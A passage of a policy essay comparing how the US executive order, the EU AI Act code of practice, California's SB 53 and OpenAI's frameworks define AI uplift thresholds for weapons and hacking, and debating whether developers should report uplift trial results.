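The US government used similar language before most of the companies did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of certain powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. One example was a model that could substantially lower "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The order covered such models even if they had safeguards meant to prevent this use.

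The order's example for hacking described powerful attacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, much as OpenAI's High threshold does now. The example didn't mention non-experts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. The code covers the risk that a model significantly lowers "barriers to entry for malicious actors" in hacking or biology. It doesn't define a novice or set a limit on how far a barrier may fall. Developers can use question sets, agent tasks, trials with people and information about past incidents as evidence. This flexibility lets them choose a method that suits the model, but it makes their results hard to compare.

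California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It addresses events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. For biological and similar weapons, the law refers to "expert-level assistance", which describes the quality of the help regardless of who receives it. The law excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

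For hacking, SB 53 covers a model that carries out an attack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This clause fits an agent that attacks on its own initiative. It is less clear whether it covers an attack that a novice starts with a one-sentence instruction and then leaves to the model. If a court decided that the instruction was meaningful supervision, the clause would not apply, even though the model had supplied nearly all the skill.

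In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how it meets the Californian law and the European code. The framework adopts California's scale of harm, at 50 deaths or $1 billion. That dollar figure is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, yet the top two tiers for biology and hacking repeat the wording of that framework's High and Critical tiers almost unchanged. A less capable model should be able to cause the smaller harm, so one would expect the tiers to be set at lower levels of capability. OpenAI also considers each model's remaining risk separately, which may catch some cases that the tiers miss.

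The governance framework also defines the recipients of help differently for hacking. Its middle tier refers to substantial uplift for "small organizations", which leaves out people working alone.

The Five Eyes, the five countries whose security agencies advised organisations to use AI for defence, issued a joint statement in the summer of 2026 that sets no threshold and places no duty on developers. As Schneier reports, it warns that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". If so, Google's promise to review its framework at least once a year may not be enough. OpenAI's framework was 16 months old when the company applied it to Astra.

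### Should developers have to report uplift?

After their trial of novice hackers, Aguirre and colleagues recommended that regulators require developers to report how much uplift their models could provide. At present, a company can announce that a model is High without publishing how much it helped anyone. Aguirre and colleagues also want standard measures of uplift and a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to actual attacks. With both, researchers could check whether the models that help people most in trials are also used most often in crimes.

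Trials take a long time, though. RAND began this one in September 2025 and published the results on 28 May 2026. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would have more than tripled in that time. OpenAI similarly says that its own tests have to keep up with more frequent releases.

Trials with people can also be expensive. Active Site's trial offered its participants almost 24,000 hours of laboratory time. At $20 an hour, their time alone would cost about $480,000. OpenAI could afford that occasionally, but a university that wanted to publish an open-weight model probably couldn't. Agent tests are much cheaper, even on AISI's hardest network, so a regulator could require them for every major release and require trials with people less often.

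Publishing the results could be dangerous too. Anthropic allows itself to remove information from its risk reports if someone could use it to cause harm, but has to disclose that it has done so. An attacker who saw only a bare result, such as a rise in novices' success from 5% to 20%, would learn which model to choose but not how to use it. The tasks, the instructions and the mistakes that participants learned to avoid are much more sensitive, and a developer could give those to a regulator in confidence.

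Removing too much from a public report would defeat its purpose. For example, AISI's result for novices' laboratory plans is hard to interpret without the success rates. A useful report would give the success rates with and without the model, the number of participants and the definition of a novice.

A developer that had to publish its model's uplift would also benefit from a low figure. It could get one by giving participants little practice with the model, leaving refusals switched on, or testing a chatbot when its customers use agents. A reporting rule would therefore need to set the conditions of the trial or require someone else to run it.
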